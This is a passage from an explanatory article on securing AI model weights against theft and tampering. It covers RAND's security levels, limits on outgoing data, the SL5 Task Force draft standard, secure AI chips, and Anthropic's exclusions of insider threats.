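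| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No sharing of machines with other organisations; two locked doors or checkpoints; regular searches for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection against the simplest radio leaks |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; advanced side-channel defences; mathematical verification of key components; supervision of everyone who enters |

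A limit on outgoing data slows a thief down however they got in. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to send. A thief could cut this to 71 years by rounding each 16-bit weight to four bits. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, which gives about 29 years. The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the higher levels also restrict what people can carry in and out.

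The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard to certify against. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The levels cover only theft of the weights. A later RAND report defines five matching levels for *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a shielded server room protects much less of them.

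### Work towards the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of choosing to do so. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard, dated March 2026. They assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public research.

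The design by Thiergart and colleagues keeps the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with shielded racks and a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several locations.

They also want AI chips that can protect themselves from their host computer. Such a chip would block the host's access to its memory, encrypt its links to other chips, resist physical tampering, and run only approved code. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on a trusted execution environment in the CPU for some of these protections, and because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

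Approving each program separately isn't enough either. One approved program might copy weights into a working area, and another might send the contents of that area to a user. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using either chips that check the order in which programs run or larger programs verified as a whole.

The draft lists several unsolved problems, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It describes what a laboratory would need and isn't evidence that any laboratory has it.

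At least one laboratory, Anthropic, has published which attackers its security standard excludes. In May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, including security measures meant to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. That month, it also changed its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

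Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded state-compromised insiders, such as a technician who installs an interposer for a foreign government. That technician is among the people best placed to attack the hardware. Because Anthropic announced the exclusion, outsiders could at least see that the policy didn't address this threat and ask who would.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main argument for the version of 24 February 2026 is that a company that slowed down alone to add safeguards would fall behind less responsible developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that preventing misuse by state-level actors would probably be difficult or impossible without help. The company had hoped to coordinate with governments on such safeguards. The difficulty is a reason not to promise to withstand a state, but nobody is responsible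 for the risk unless a government agrees to take it on.

### Would the money do more good in software security?

Ordinary software security seems a better investment than hardware defences, because it stops the attacks that happen most often. For example, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models, without needing to flip any bits, and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

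For the small company with the shared GPU, the objection is mostly right. It should make sure that strangers can't reach its server before it worries about memory chips. But the hardware defences it needs are mainly settings and contract terms, and they reduce speed only modestly. It can also run a simple test for both swapped weights and flipped bits, by sending the model harmful requests and checking that it refuses them. The original model at Prime Intellect refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests in one test. If it treated each request independently, it would have about a three-in-a-billion chance of answering five in a row, so five answers would be strong evidence that someone had changed the model.

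Software security reaches its limits sooner for the camera. Encryption and a locked-down operating system are worth having, but they do little against an owner who opens the case and measures the chip. Masking the weights would help, but it adds a large overhead. Rather than pay for masking or more software security, the company may do better to keep its most valuable model on a server and put a simpler one in the camera.

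RAND generally advises organisations to complete one security level before paying for the next, which gives the objection some support. But it tells those that need to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early. It also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A frontier laboratory can install a software update within days, while a new chip or a shielded building takes years. If it secured its software first, it would then have to rely on locks and staff vetting for years while it waited for chips that resist physical attack.
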